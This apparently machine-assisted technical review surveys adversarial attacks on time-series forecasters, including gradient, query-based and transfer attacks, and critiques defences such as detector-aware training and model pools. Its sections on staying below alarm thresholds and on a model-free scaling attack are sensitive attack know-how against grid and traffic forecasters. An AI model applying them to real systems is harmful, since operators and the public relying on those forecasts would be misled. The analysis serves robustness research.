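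Small steps also help a targeted attack. An attacker aiming for a forecast of 2.4 overshoots to 2.34 with one FGSM step, because that step always uses the whole budget. Three steps of 0.02, each lowering the forecast by 0.032, bring it to 2.404.

An attacker without access to gradients can estimate them by changing each reading slightly in turn, resubmitting the window and dividing the change in the loss by the change in the reading. For a window of 128 readings, this takes 129 queries per step, including one for the unchanged window. Zhang and colleagues also test a search that uses fewer queries per step, which tries a random direction and keeps the step if the loss rises.

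Feng and colleagues argue that gradient-sign methods are weaker than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also comes from image research. That attack uses a general-purpose optimiser to minimise the size of the change plus the forecast's distance from the target. Their version, Fre-CW, adds a term for the distance between the frequency spectra. With PatchTST on ETTm1, the mean squared distance to the target fell from 0.300 without an attack to 0.196 with FGSM, 0.171 with PGD, 0.125 with Carlini–Wagner and 0.117 with Fre-CW.

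The results for DLinear suggest that part of this advantage comes from a poorly tuned PGD. DLinear is linear, so the squared distance to the target has no local minima to trap the search. PGD with small enough steps should therefore come so close to the best change within the limit that no other method with the same limit could do noticeably better. Yet on ETTm2, data from a second electrical transformer, PGD stopped at 0.103 while Fre-CW reached 0.068. On the electricity-load data, PGD ended further from the target than the single step of FGSM (0.110 against 0.101). A model that withstands a poorly tuned PGD may thus still be easy to attack.

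### The first attacks on neural forecasters

In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) applied the image attacks FGSM and BIM to a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a GRU. The models predicted a household's power use from 14 hours of readings of seven variables, and Google's opening share price from 60 days of prices and trading volumes. Mode and Hoque set ε = 0.2 for both attacks and ran BIM for 200 steps of 0.001. The table shows the rise in root mean squared error (RMSE).

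| Model | Power, FGSM | Power, BIM | Share price, FGSM | Share price, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 19.9% | 25.9% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% | 12.9% | 27.2% |
| GRU | 11.0% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 28.9% |

The largest rise, 35.2%, corresponds to an MSE degradation ratio of 1.83. Individual forecasts changed much more. For one hour in the power data, the CNN predicted 2.10 kW from the clean input, 1.36 kW under FGSM and 0.37 kW under BIM.

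Mode and Hoque describe the changes as imperceptible, but the limit of 0.2 was not especially small. The normalised share prices they quote lie between 0.5 and 1, which suggests that they scaled the data to run from 0 to 1. If so, the limit is a fifth of the range. BIM's changes looked closer to the original series than FGSM's because of its settings. It took 200 steps of 0.001, so a reading reached the limit only if every step went the same way. Mode and Hoque didn't compare the attacks with random noise of the same size, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm comes from choosing the direction of the changes.

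Changes computed on one network can also raise the error of others. BIM changes computed on the CNN raised the error of the LSTM and the GRU by 18% to 24%, which is 81% to 89% of the rise from attacking those networks directly. An attacker could therefore cause most of that rise using a substitute model trained on the same data.

On the share prices, FGSM changes made for the CNN raised the LSTM's error by 16.9%, while those made for the LSTM itself raised it by 12.9%. The changes made for the LSTM therefore can't have been close to the worst possible ones. A single gradient step evidently gives a poor estimate of how vulnerable a recurrent network is.

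### Forecasts made by sampling

Gradient attacks need a forecast that is a differentiable function of the input, and some probabilistic forecasters don't obviously provide one. In DeepAR, a widely used example, an LSTM outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for the next value. The program draws a random value from this distribution, feeds it back as the next input and repeats this to the end of the horizon. Each run gives one possible future, and the forecast is the average of many runs.

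Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, worked out how to attack these models. The attacker picks a statistic χ of the future path, such as the load at hour 18 or the return after ten days, and a target t for its expected value. The attack then minimises

‖δ‖ + c · distance(E[χ(path)], t)

for several values of c, and keeps the best result whose δ is within the budget.

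The gradient of the expected value is hard to compute. No formula exists for it, because each random draw affects all later ones, so the program can only average over sampled paths. A sampled number also has no obvious derivative with respect to the input, since changing the input changes the distribution the number is drawn from. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared two ways to estimate this gradient.

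The score-function estimator leaves the samples as they are and asks how a change in the input would alter their probability. With N sampled paths, the gradient is approximately

(1/N) · Σ χ(pathₙ) · ∇ log q(pathₙ | x + δ)

where q is the probability density that the model assigns to a path. The input moves so that paths with a high value of the statistic become more likely.

The reparametrisation estimator separates the randomness from the input by writing each draw as mean + η × standard deviation, where η comes from a standard normal distribution and so doesn't depend on the input. Once the η's are fixed, each path is an ordinary function of the input, and the gradient is the average of the paths' derivatives.

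A one-step example shows why the choice between reparametrisation and the score function matters. Suppose the forecast distribution has mean w·x = 10 and standard deviation 1, and the statistic is the forecast value itself. The true gradient is w, and reparametrisation gives exactly w for every sample. The score function gives w × (10η + η²), where η is the sample's deviation from the mean. This averages w but has a standard deviation of about 10w. With 50 samples, the number Dang-Nhu and colleagues used, the average has a standard error of 1.4w, so the estimate often has the wrong sign. Subtracting the mean from the statistic, a standard correction, would reduce this error to 0.2w.

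They attacked two models. An LSTM received 241 daily prices of an S&P 500 share and predicted the next ten, and a ready-made DeepAR model received 168 hours of household electricity use and predicted the next 24. For the shares, they measured the budget as the square root of the sum of squared relative changes, so a budget of 0.016 allows a change of 1.6% in one price or 0.16% in each of 100. At a budget of 0.1, reparametrisation flipped the model's buy or sell signal in 16% more cases than the score function did.

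Dang-Nhu and colleagues turned a trading strategy's profit into a loss with a perturbation budget of 0.016. But they computed the attack's targets from the true future returns and let the attacker alter the inputs for every share. Someone who knew those returns would not need to attack a model. The result therefore shows the strategy's worst-case sensitivity more than what a real attacker could achieve.

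The electricity attack used no such knowledge, because its target was the model's own forecast for hour 18, raised or lowered by half. With a budget of 0.8, the median forecast rose by about 15% or fell by about 20%. If the budget is relative, as it was for the shares, this amounts to a change of about 6% in each of the 168 readings. The attacked forecast typically stayed close to the original for the first few hours and then drifted away. The model feeds each forecast value back in as input, which lets a small early shift grow, but the attack's target also covered only hour 18 and not the hours before it.

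### Attacks through other series

A forecaster that reads several series together gives the attacker another way in. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, spoil the forecast of one series without touching its history, by changing a few of the others. An attacker might, for instance, trade in some shares to mislead a model's forecast for a different one. The objective is the same as before, the squared distance between the expected statistic and a target, with three constraints:

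- The history of the target series stays unchanged.
- At most κ other series change.
- No reading changes by more than η.

Finding the best κ series exactly requires running an attack on every possible combination, and there are over 50 billion combinations for 369 candidates and κ = 5. The deterministic version of the attack avoids this by running PGD on all the series at once. It then adds up the absolute changes in each series, keeps the κ series with the largest totals and resets the rest. The result is only a rough approximation, because PGD computes all the changes to be applied together, including those to the target series itself, and the method doesn't recompute the changes it keeps after removing the others.

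For each series, the probabilistic version learns a probability of changing it and a normal distribution from which to draw the change. It scales the probabilities so that the expected number of altered series is at most κ. Because the procedure is differentiable, gradient descent can optimise the choice of series and the changes together.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on DeepVAR, a multivariate relative of DeepAR, with ten series at a time from four datasets: electricity use of individual customers, occupancy of San Francisco car lanes, New York taxi rides and daily views of Wikipedia pages. The targets were half and double the model's forecast, and they reported whichever gave the larger error. They measured error with the weighted quantile loss, which compares nine quantiles of the forecast distribution with the outcome and divides by the size of the outcomes. The table gives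 the degradation ratio for the undefended model, with the deterministic attack before the slash and the probabilistic one after.

| Dataset | κ = 1 | κ = 5 | κ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.20 / 1.50 | 2.02 / 3.14 | 2.90 / 3.55 |
| Traffic | 0.96 / 1.06 | 1.21 / 1.19 | 2.03 / 1.78 |
| Taxi | 1.08 / 1.20 | 1.67 / 1.58 | 2.11 / 2.05 |
| Wikipedia | 1.48 / 1.86 | 2.59 / 3.05 | 3.82 / 4.84 |

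The indirect attack clearly works when the attacker can change at least half of the series. With a single series, the effect is smaller and less certain. On the traffic data, the deterministic attack slightly lowered the error when it altered one or three series, perhaps because the changes it kept had little effect without those it had removed. In a second traffic test, with one target series instead of two, it raised the error at every level. Liu and colleagues conclude that the probabilistic attack is generally stronger. This holds throughout on the electricity and Wikipedia data, but on the taxi and traffic data the deterministic attack does more harm when κ is 5 or more.

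These changes are large. The limit η is half of the largest past value, so if a customer's consumption peaked at 10 kW, the attacker may alter every hourly reading by up to 5 kW. The attack alters few series, but a simple check of those series would probably reveal it. The experiment therefore shows that altering one series can harm the forecast for another, but not how much harm would be possible under a tight limit.

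The harm also depends on what the model has learned about how the series relate to each other. Liu and colleagues used DeepAR, which forecasts each series separately, to compute a change to one electricity series, then fed the changed series to DeepVAR. The loss for the target series rose from 0.288 to 0.322. It rose to 0.390 when they used DeepVAR itself to compute the change.

### Attacks on selected time steps

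An attacker can also save effort and attract less attention by changing only a few time steps. Su and colleagues describe a method by Wu and others that computes an FGSM-style change for the whole window. It then masks each time step in turn to measure how much the forecast depends on it, and keeps the change only at the most important steps.

Masking can miss the reading where a small change does the most harm. Masking a reading by setting it to zero moves a linear forecast by the weight times the reading, whereas the attack moves it by the weight times ε. In the three-weight example, masking moves the forecast by 2.0, 0.3 and 0.8, so the first reading looks the most important, but the third is the best single reading to attack because it has the largest weight. Ranking the readings by the size of their gradients would find it.

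According to Su and colleagues, Jiao and others select whole windows to attack instead of individual steps. They train one classifier to choose the windows and another to predict whether to push the forecast up or down. The second classifier partly makes up for the attacker not knowing the future, because it helps the attack add to the existing error. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) choose when to attack a live stream, and report that attacking fewer than 10% of time steps multiplied the error by up to 2.42.

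### What makes a forecaster easy to attack

The more inputs a forecaster has, the more small effects an attacker can add up, whether the inputs come from a longer window or from extra series. In a linear model with equal weights, the worst change shifts the forecast 9.8 times as much as typical noise of the same size for one series of 96 steps, and 31 times as much for ten such series. Longer windows and more series often improve accuracy, so this weakness can grow as forecasts get better.

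A model's reliance on recent values matters most when the attacker can change only a few readings. Zhang and colleagues found that the steps closest to the forecast horizon tend to be the most vulnerable, so their attacks change the last part of the window by default. An attacker who can change every reading benefits more from a model that spreads its weight across many readings.

Indirect attacks, which perturb other series to change the target's forecast, work only if the model uses those series to forecast the target. PatchTST and DLinear forecast each channel from its own history alone, so the gradient of one channel's forecast with respect to any other channel is exactly zero, and the attack of Liu and colleagues can't affect them. But these models also ignore any useful information in the other series, and an attacker who can reach the target's own history can still change every step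 of it.

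## Could an attack work on a running system without being noticed?

An attack on a running forecaster could probably go unnoticed, but it would do much less damage than many published results suggest. Most published attacks compute a separate change for every input window, use the true future values and face no alarm system. Researchers have tested them on recorded data and in simulations, and none of the studies cited documents an attack on a forecaster in use. The nearest real precedent is Stuxnet, malware that replayed recorded sensor data to hide its sabotage of industrial equipment. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) cites it as proof that replayed readings can cause serious harm, but Stuxnet attacked a control system, not a forecaster.

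### One change for each reading

An attack is weaker if each reading can have only one false value, because a reading's weight changes from one overlapping window to the next. For example, an attacker who can change each reading by 0.1 might want every forecast from the forecaster with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8 to be too high. A new reading has weight 0.8 at first, −0.3 one step later and 0.5 one step after that, so the best changes to it are +0.1, then −0.1, then +0.1. Each forecast then rises by 0.16. If the reading can have only one false value, the best change is +0.1 throughout, and each forecast rises by only 0.1. For the earlier forecaster with 96 weights of size 0.05, the same restriction cuts the average rise from 0.48 to 0.10.

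Whether the restriction applies depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who tampers with a sensor can falsify each reading only once, while one who controls the connection between the database and the forecaster could send a different history every hour. Su and colleagues point out that such repeated changes are easy to detect. The operator only has to compare the time steps that successive inputs share.

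To find changes that respect the restriction, Su and colleagues treat the change pₜ to the reading at time t as a single variable shared by all the windows that contain it. They add up the gradients from those windows:

gₜ = Σ ∂ loss(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) / ∂pₜ, over all windows i that contain time t

If the sum is positive, raising the reading makes the forecasts worse overall, even if some of them improve. The attack then moves the reading by 1% of its size in the harmful direction and repeats this ten times, up to a limit of 10%. It also uses momentum, so each step partly follows the direction of earlier ones.

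They tested the method on four forecasters: TimesNet, iTransformer, SegRNN and FreTS, a fully connected network that works on frequencies. The table gives the average rise in MSE when the attacker changes each reading only once. In the transfer tests, the attacker computes the changes on one model and uses them against the other three.

| Test | FGSM | Shared-change method |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, white-box | 6.1% | 10.9% |
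| ETTh1, transfer | 4.28% | 6.48% |
| Electricity, white-box | 8.0% | 25.7% |
| Electricity, transfer | 4.39% | 7.99% |
| Traffic, white-box | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Traffic, transfer | 0.58% | 2.09% |

Attacks can have far larger effects without the restriction. When Su and colleagues let each window have its own changes, FGSM raised TimesNet's error on the traffic data by 85.9%, and the strongest method raised it by 105%. When each reading could have only one change, FGSM raised the error by 3.8% and the shared-change method raised it by 15.5%.

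The fall from 85.9% to 3.8% exaggerates how much consistency weakens an attack. To make FGSM consistent, Su and colleagues computed its changes for each window separately, then randomly picked one of the changes computed for each reading. This mixes changes meant for different windows, so they partly cancel. The 15.5% figure is a better guide to what a consistent attacker can achieve, although a more effective search might raise it.

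PGD's small step size also weakened it in these tests. Without the restriction, PGD raised TimesNet's error by 59.6%, less than FGSM did with a single step, because ten steps of 1% can't always move a reading from its random start to the limit. For example, a reading that starts at −5% can only get to +5%.

The shared-change method avoids contradictory values, but it needs future readings that an attacker on a running system doesn't have. The last window to contain a reading starts with that reading, and if the window and horizon are each 96 hours, its target ends 191 hours later. The gradient for one reading therefore depends on the true values for nearly the next eight days. An attacker who has to falsify each reading as it arrives could use forecasts in place of these values, but Su and colleagues didn't test how much this would weaken the attack.

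They also found that the MSE under attack fell as the window grew from 48 to 120 steps, although a longer window gives an attacker more readings to change. They attribute the fall to the extra context. With longer windows, a shared change also has to work in more of them. Their comparison shows the total MSE and not the rise caused by the attack, so a lower clean error may also account for some of the fall.

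### Choosing the moment to attack

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues designed INTARG for an attacker who sees a live stream and can store only the most recent days of data. The attacker has white-box access to a convolutional network that predicts household power use one minute ahead. A second model produces a prediction interval for each forecast. INTARG attacks with FGSM, BIM or a variant with momentum whenever the interval is among the widest tenth of recent ones.

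The reported factor of 2.42 compares INTARG with an attack that ignores the intervals and changes a similar share of steps, not with the clean forecast. It also covers only the attacked steps. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues give no clean error for those steps, so the factor doesn't show how much the attack damages the forecasts overall.

INTARG's selection rule makes the comparison harder to interpret. The rule is meant to attack when the model is most confident, and it treats a wide interval as a sign of high confidence. But a wide interval normally means low confidence, and the paper itself explains that the intervals widen in volatile periods. INTARG therefore seems to pick the moments that are hardest to predict, when the error would be large even without an attack.

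The results at different limits on BIM's changes support this reading. On one household's data, tripling the limit from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the non-selective attack's error from 0.129 to 0.287, but INTARG's only from 0.280 to 0.310. If the changes caused most of INTARG's error, tripling the limit should have raised it more.

The changes also seem to break the rule of one change per reading, because INTARG alters the input only at the chosen steps. A reading altered in one window would then return to its true value in the next.

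Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also tried to detect the attacks with a method that examines how inputs lie relative to their neighbours inside the network. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. With BIM at the lowest limit, the score was 0.434 for the non-selective attack and 0.248 for INTARG. INTARG isn't designed to evade this detector, so an attacker who adapted to it might lower the score further.

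### Attacks without access to the model

A transfer attack assumes that the attacker can train a substitute model on similar data and that the two models share weaknesses. How much they share varies greatly. Mode and Hoque found that changes computed on one network caused most of the possible damage to two others. In the traffic test without the restriction, however, the FGSM changes that raised TimesNet's error by 85.9% raised the other three models' error by only 0.2% on average, and SegRNN became slightly more accurate.

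Changes shared across many windows transfer somewhat better between models, though their average effect in the same traffic test was still only 0.9%. Su and colleagues show examples in which the shared changes computed on four different models look alike, whereas those from a standard attack differ widely. Adding the gradients of many windows probably removes details that matter to only one model.

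An attacker can train a model to replace most of the queries to the target. In *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from nVITA, a black-box attack that changes only a few values in each window but has to query the target repeatedly. They trained a model on inputs that nVITA had already altered, so that it could produce similar changes for new inputs. They report effects comparable to nVITA's with far fewer queries, and some success against other forecasters.

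This approach assumes that harmful changes follow a pattern that a model can learn, and that the attacker has collected enough examples. Collecting them requires queries to the target or to a similar model, so the attack is most useful when the attacker wants to alter many later windows. If the operator retrains the forecaster, the learned pattern may no longer fit it.

### Staying below an alarm threshold

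Researchers conventionally limit an attack to changing each reading by at most 10%, but a real attacker has to avoid setting off an alarm. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) therefore require the attack to evade a detector instead of staying within a size limit. They study Spacetime, a state-space forecaster, and prove that its decoder alone can reproduce the Kalman predictor, the best linear forecast for a series in which each value depends linearly on earlier ones. In their main test, Spacetime uses the previous 84 hours of one customer's electricity load to predict the next 12, with an average error of 6.5%.

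The operator has several earlier forecasts for each hour. When the reading for that hour arrives, the detector computes a score from the reading and the average of those forecasts, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold δ. The operator sets δ to keep false alarms at an acceptable rate, and an attack counts as stealthy if it doesn't raise that rate. The attack is adaptive because the attacker knows the forecaster, the detector and the threshold. It follows the gradient as PGD does and stops just before a step would trigger the alarm.

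Anand and Pappas tried two scores. The first is the size of the prediction error, with a threshold that gives two or three false alarms a year. The second comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to two numbers and then reconstructs it from them, distorting unusual inputs. The threshold for the second score gives four or five false alarms a month.

In the attack algorithm, the error-based detector compares the new forecast with its target instead of comparing a received reading with earlier forecasts, so the threshold δ directly limits the forecast error. With δ = 400, the squared errors over 12 hours can add up to at most 400², which limits the MAE to 400/√12, or about 115. The measured MAE was 46.2 on clean data and 107.9 under attack, close to this limit. A stricter threshold would have reduced the damage but caused more false alarms.

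### Training against stealthy attacks

To build the defence, Anand and Pappas first trained the forecaster on clean data, then attacked 1,000 training windows and continued training on the attacked inputs with the true future values as targets. They did this with each detector and, for comparison, with an ordinary size limit. The table gives the results for 50 test windows. The last column, which is not in their paper, subtracts the clean MAE before dividing by the size of the attack.

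| Limit on the attacker | Clean MAE | Attack size (ℓ2) | MAE under attack | MAE per unit of attack | Added MAE per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder detector | 46.4 | 634 | 224.9 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Error-based detector | 46.2 | 236 | 107.9 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Size limit | 46.4 | 397 | 153.9 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Anand and Pappas report that training against a detector reduces the MAE under attack by up to 10%. That figure is the drop in error per unit of attack, from 0.39 with the size limit to 0.35 with the autoencoder detector. But the MAE itself was higher with the autoencoder detector, because the attacks that passed it were much larger.

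Dividing the whole MAE by the attack size also favours the model that faced the largest attack, since its clean error makes up a smaller part of the total. Subtracting the clean error first reverses the order of the three models and leaves almost no difference between them. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer training against a detector over training with a size limit. It also can't show how much either kind of training helps, because the table has no result for the original model under attack.

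Tests on two other datasets allow a fairer comparison, because the attacks on the original and retrained models were the same size. On San Francisco traffic data, retraining lowered the MAE under attack by 5% but raised the clean MAE by 6%. On daily births in the United States, it lowered the MAE under attack from 380.3 to 367.2. The attack raised the error by only 1.2 before retraining and 1.1 afterwards, so nearly all of this gain came from lower error on clean data rather than greater robustness.

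### A stealthy attack that needs no model

Anand and Pappas also show how to stay below the error-based threshold without access to the forecaster. They assume that the forecaster is accurate and responds almost linearly, so that multiplying the whole window by some factor multiplies the forecast by about the same factor. For an accurate forecaster, the largest factor that avoids an alarm is roughly

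1 + δ / ‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the true future values. If the load will be 700 kW in each of the next 12 hours, ‖y‖ is 700 × √12, or about 2,425. With δ = 400, the attacker can multiply every reading by almost 1.165, which raises each forecast by about 115 kW.

This model-free attack caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size, but PGD was a weak baseline. On the births data, PGD raised the MAE only from 379.1 to 379.5, while the model-free attack raised it to 922.4. The model-free attack is designed to use almost all of the allowed perturbation, whereas PGD with very small steps may stop far short of the limit.

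The attacker still needs the threshold and either the true future values or a good forecast of them. Multiplying all 84 readings at once also changes readings the system has already received, which a comparison of successive inputs would reveal. An attacker who scales only new readings needs 84 hours to fill the window.

### Which state-space models are easiest to attack

Replacing Spacetime's nonlinear parts with linear ones makes its forecast equal to a matrix H times the input window. A change to the input with an ℓ2 norm of 1 can then move the forecast by at most the largest singular value of H. Anand and Pappas use this to identify which parts of the network make it vulnerable.

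The main danger is instability. At each step, the model multiplies its hidden state by a matrix whose spectral radius determines whether the effect of earlier readings grows or fades. Over 84 steps, a reading's effect grows about 60-fold if the radius is 1.05 and shrinks to about 1% if it is 0.95. Long input windows are therefore dangerous when the encoder is unstable, as are long forecast horizons when the decoder is unstable, because the decoder feeds its own predictions back in.

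Small linear models trained on a noisy sine wave became easier to attack as the window or the horizon grew. But an unstable encoder can't have been the cause in the window test, because the encoder's radius was between 0.87 and 0.93. The horizon experiment doesn't test the predicted exponential growth, because the decoder's radius with feedback was almost exactly 1.

A detector can also miss attacks that would exceed any size limit. In some linear systems, a steadily growing input can leave the output almost unchanged while the hidden state becomes enormous. The detector raises no alarm until the state overflows or the attack stops, and then the forecast fails. One of the small trained models had the property that makes this possible, but Anand and Pappas didn't carry out the attack.

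### Detection by comparing models

An operator can also look for attacks by running several forecasters and comparing their outputs. *RobustFTS*, a 2026 defence for financial forecasters, raises an alarm when forecasts from models with different architectures diverge. This check detected 89.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs. The complete defence also adds noise in proportion to market volatility and trains on attacks limited to realistic price changes. It raised the share of robust predictions from 12.4% to 73.2% and the RMSE on clean inputs by 2%.

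A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for continuous use. With one forecast an hour, it would produce 438 false alarms a year, compared with two or three for the error-based detector in the electricity test. If one input in a thousand were attacked, fewer than 2% of the alarms at the 5% rate would be genuine.

Disagreement reveals an attack only if the attack affects the models differently. Changes that transfer well would move all the forecasts together. An adaptive attacker could compute such changes on all the models at once, with a penalty for disagreement. *RobustFTS* did not test adaptive attacks, so the 89.4% applies only to attackers who ignore the detector.

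Anand and colleagues use the pretrained forecaster TimesFM as a second attack detector in industrial plants whose first detector relies on a mathematical model of the plant. An attacker who knows that model can push the operator's estimate of the plant's condition away from the truth without triggering the first detector. TimesFM predicts each sensor's next reading from that sensor's history alone. The second detector combines the prediction errors of all the sensors into one score, scaled by how large and how correlated those errors were during a clean period. Readings that trigger an alarm don't enter the history, so they can't influence later predictions.

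They tested this on a simulated mass on a spring and a simulated power grid with 34 measurements. In both, the second detector caught attacks that the first one missed. It also kept raising alarms when the attacker replayed old readings in a loop, whereas the first detector responded only briefly. The loops were only 21 readings long for the spring and 11 for the grid. A longer recording might be harder to recognise.

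The attacker in these main tests didn't know about the second detector. Anand and colleagues ran one adaptive test of ten trials, with a single sensor on the spring. The attacker could query both detectors and adjusted the attack over 20 rounds of random search. The average shift in the estimated state fell from 0.637 for the original attack to 0.007 for one that evaded both detectors.

This is encouraging, but a short random search may miss much better attacks, and Anand and colleagues call the test preliminary. The spring is also very predictable, with sensor noise of only 0.01 on a movement of about 1. Electricity demand or traffic is much harder to predict, so a detector would need a looser threshold to avoid constant false alarms, and an attacker could make larger changes without being detected.

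### Changing the model over time

A moving-target defence varies the deployed model so that an attacker can't prepare for a fixed one. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) make a pool of copies of one trained transformer. They add random noise to one part of each copy, such as its attention or output layer, then train the copies on attacked inputs. For each forecast, the system picks several copies at random and averages their predictions.

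On household appliance energy data, BIM with a limit of 0.5 raised the undefended transformer's RMSE to 3.86, compared with 0.079 for MorphStrata. The inputs and the target run from 0 to 1, so the attacker could change every reading by up to half its range, which any operator would notice. The undefended forecasts were off by almost four times the full range of past consumption. Restricting them to that range would have removed most of the error without a pool of models.

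The random choice of models may not explain the improvement, because each pool had trained on the type of attack it faced in the test and the undefended model had not. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't test a single transformer with this training, which would show what the random choice adds. Adding the noise to the whole network instead of one part gave nearly the same result, an RMSE of 0.079.

MorphStrata's error on the appliance data also hardly changed as the limit rose from 0.1 to 0.5. A model that ignored most of its input would give the same result. Its error on clean data would help rule this out, but Bhardwaj and colleagues report only errors under attack.

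On weather data from Jena in Germany, MorphStrata did worse than no defence under the paper's version of FGSM. At a limit of 0.5, its RMSE was 0.303, against 0.159 for the undefended transformer. That version adds random noise up to the limit and then takes a gradient step of only 0.02, so at high limits it mostly tests resistance to noise. The pool with noise in the whole network had an RMSE of 0.072 in the same test, so the choice of which part of the network to alter can greatly affect the error.

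Bhardwaj and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who knows the pool could average the gradient over all its members and look for a change that harms most of them. Since the pool stays fixed after training, the attacker would have to do this only once. The operator has to train many models, which took 6 to 91 times as long as training the single undefended transformer.

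## Are large pretrained forecasting models more robust?

Pretraining on many datasets can make forecasts of unfamiliar series more accurate, but tests so far don't show that it makes them more robust. Of the 21 models Zhao and colleagues compared under structured faults, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had the three highest average degradation ratios. Under deliberate attacks, the rise in error ranges from small to almost fiftyfold, depending heavily on the attack method and budget.

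### Zero-shot forecasting and the attacker's access

In zero-shot forecasting, a model predicts a series it has never trained on, using only the look-back window and its fixed parameters. An operator with little historical data can therefore start forecasting at once. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared zero-shot forecasts from Chronos-2 with those of ARIMA, a classical statistical model, on a dataset called EdgeTraffic. Chronos-2 had a percentage error of 17% at ten steps ahead and 28% at 1,800, while ARIMA had 22% and more than 65%.

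Zero-shot use also helps attackers. A utility that trains its own forecaster can keep the parameters private, but if it uses a public model without fine-tuning, an attacker can download the same parameters, compute exact gradients and test perturbations before using them. A weakness found once may then affect every organisation that uses the model.

White-box attacks become feasible when operators run open models from sites such as Hugging Face, as Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*. TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster, is available only through an interface that returns forecasts, but an attacker can still query it as a customer and so experiment on the model the victim uses.

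### Attacks on six pretrained models

Zhang and colleagues attacked six pretrained models on eight datasets from GIFT-Eval, a collection of forecasting tests. The data cover road traffic, cloud computing, electricity load, transformers, sales, weather, solar power and births. Besides TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos, they tested three models:

- TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a small gating network sends each part of the input to a few of many subnetworks.
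- UniTS trained on several kinds of time-series task, not only forecasting.
- TabPFN-TS adapts a network originally built for tables of data.

They used PGD with 300 steps where gradients were available, and two query-based attacks: SimBA, a random search, and ZOO, which estimates gradients.

Their main measure is the relative error deviation (RED). For untargeted attacks, it is the degradation ratio minus 1, so a RED of 1 means the error has doubled. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. The table gives the average over the eight datasets, with the lowest and highest dataset scores in brackets. This average is not in their paper. Each dataset score is an average over 16 budgets.

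| Model | RED under PGD | RED under SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 (14.6 to 48.8) | 2.24 (0.96 to 3.99) |
| Moirai | 0.92 (0.31 to 1.63) | 0.40 (0.06 to 0.72) |
| UniTS | 0.47 (0.06 to 1.46) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.23) |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 (0.04 to 0.81) | 0.77 (0.37 to 1.60) |
| TabPFN-TS | no test | 1.35 (0.52 to 2.50) |
| Chronos | no test | 0.43 (0.05 to 1.11) |

On solar power, TimesFM had a RED of 48.8, meaning that the attack raised its error to almost 50 times the clean value. The clean error was 0.36, so the attacked forecasts missed by roughly 18 times the average solar output. A check against the plant's capacity would reject such forecasts.

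Targeted attacks are a more practical concern because the forecasts they produce can look plausible. When the target was a scaled, inverted or drifting version of the clean forecast, PGD reduced the distance between the model's forecast and the target by 58% to 80% for TimesFM and by 32% to 64% for Moirai.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that accurate models are often more vulnerable. TimesFM fits this pattern, but UniTS was almost as accurate on clean data and had a far lower RED. TabPFN-TS had the highest clean error on seven of the eight datasets but was still the second most vulnerable model under SimBA.

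*Severe but Harmless* (2026) warns that public pretraining collections contain exact copies of standard benchmarks, so some clean errors may also be too low and the REDs therefore too high.

### How small were the changes?

According to the abstract, even minimal perturbations can change forecasts substantially, but the scores in the table also include results for large perturbations. Each of the 16 budgets combines a share *r* of altered readings with a maximum change of ε times the window's variance, where *r* and ε each take the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

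In a standardised series, the variance and the standard deviation are both 1, so the smallest budget lets the attacker change 32 of the 128 readings by a quarter of a standard deviation each. The largest lets the attacker change every reading by a full standard deviation. On average, the attacker may change 80 readings by 0.625 standard deviations each, which would often be visible on a chart.

Even a simple linear model would do badly under the largest budget. The forecast from the earlier model with 96 weights of size 0.05 would move by 4.8 standard deviations. If that model's clean MSE were 0.4 with normally distributed errors, its RED would be about 8.5. Zhang and colleagues test neither a forecaster trained on each dataset nor random noise of the same size as the attacks, so their results compare pretrained models with each other but can't show whether pretraining makes a forecaster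 easier to attack.

The scaling rule also makes the allowed change depend on the choice of units when a series isn't standardised, because variance is measured in squared units. If a load has a standard deviation of 10 kW, its variance is 100, and ε = 0.25 allows a change of 25 kW, or 2.5 standard deviations. The same load in megawatts has a variance of 0.0001, and the same ε allows only 0.025 kW. Scaling the limit by the standard deviation would avoid this.

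### TimeMoE and gradient masking

TimeMoE has the lowest average RED under PGD, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its sparse structure may make it more robust. But SimBA, which has no access to the gradients, did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets. On the Jena weather data, the RED was 0.04 under PGD and 0.41 under SimBA. PGD therefore failed to find harmful changes to the input that a white-box attacker could find by running SimBA.

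This is the usual sign of gradient masking, in which a model seems robust because its gradients are uninformative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's gating may disrupt the gradients. The gradient reflects the experts that the gating network has chosen, but not how the output would change if it chose others.

For example, suppose a model has two experts. One forecasts 2 − 0.1x and is used when a reading x is below 1, and the other always forecasts 3 and is used otherwise. At x = 0.95 the forecast is 1.905. An attacker who wants to raise the forecast and can change x by 0.1 would follow the gradient and lower x to 0.85, which gives 1.915. Trying x = 1.05 instead would switch the model to the second expert and raise the forecast to 3.

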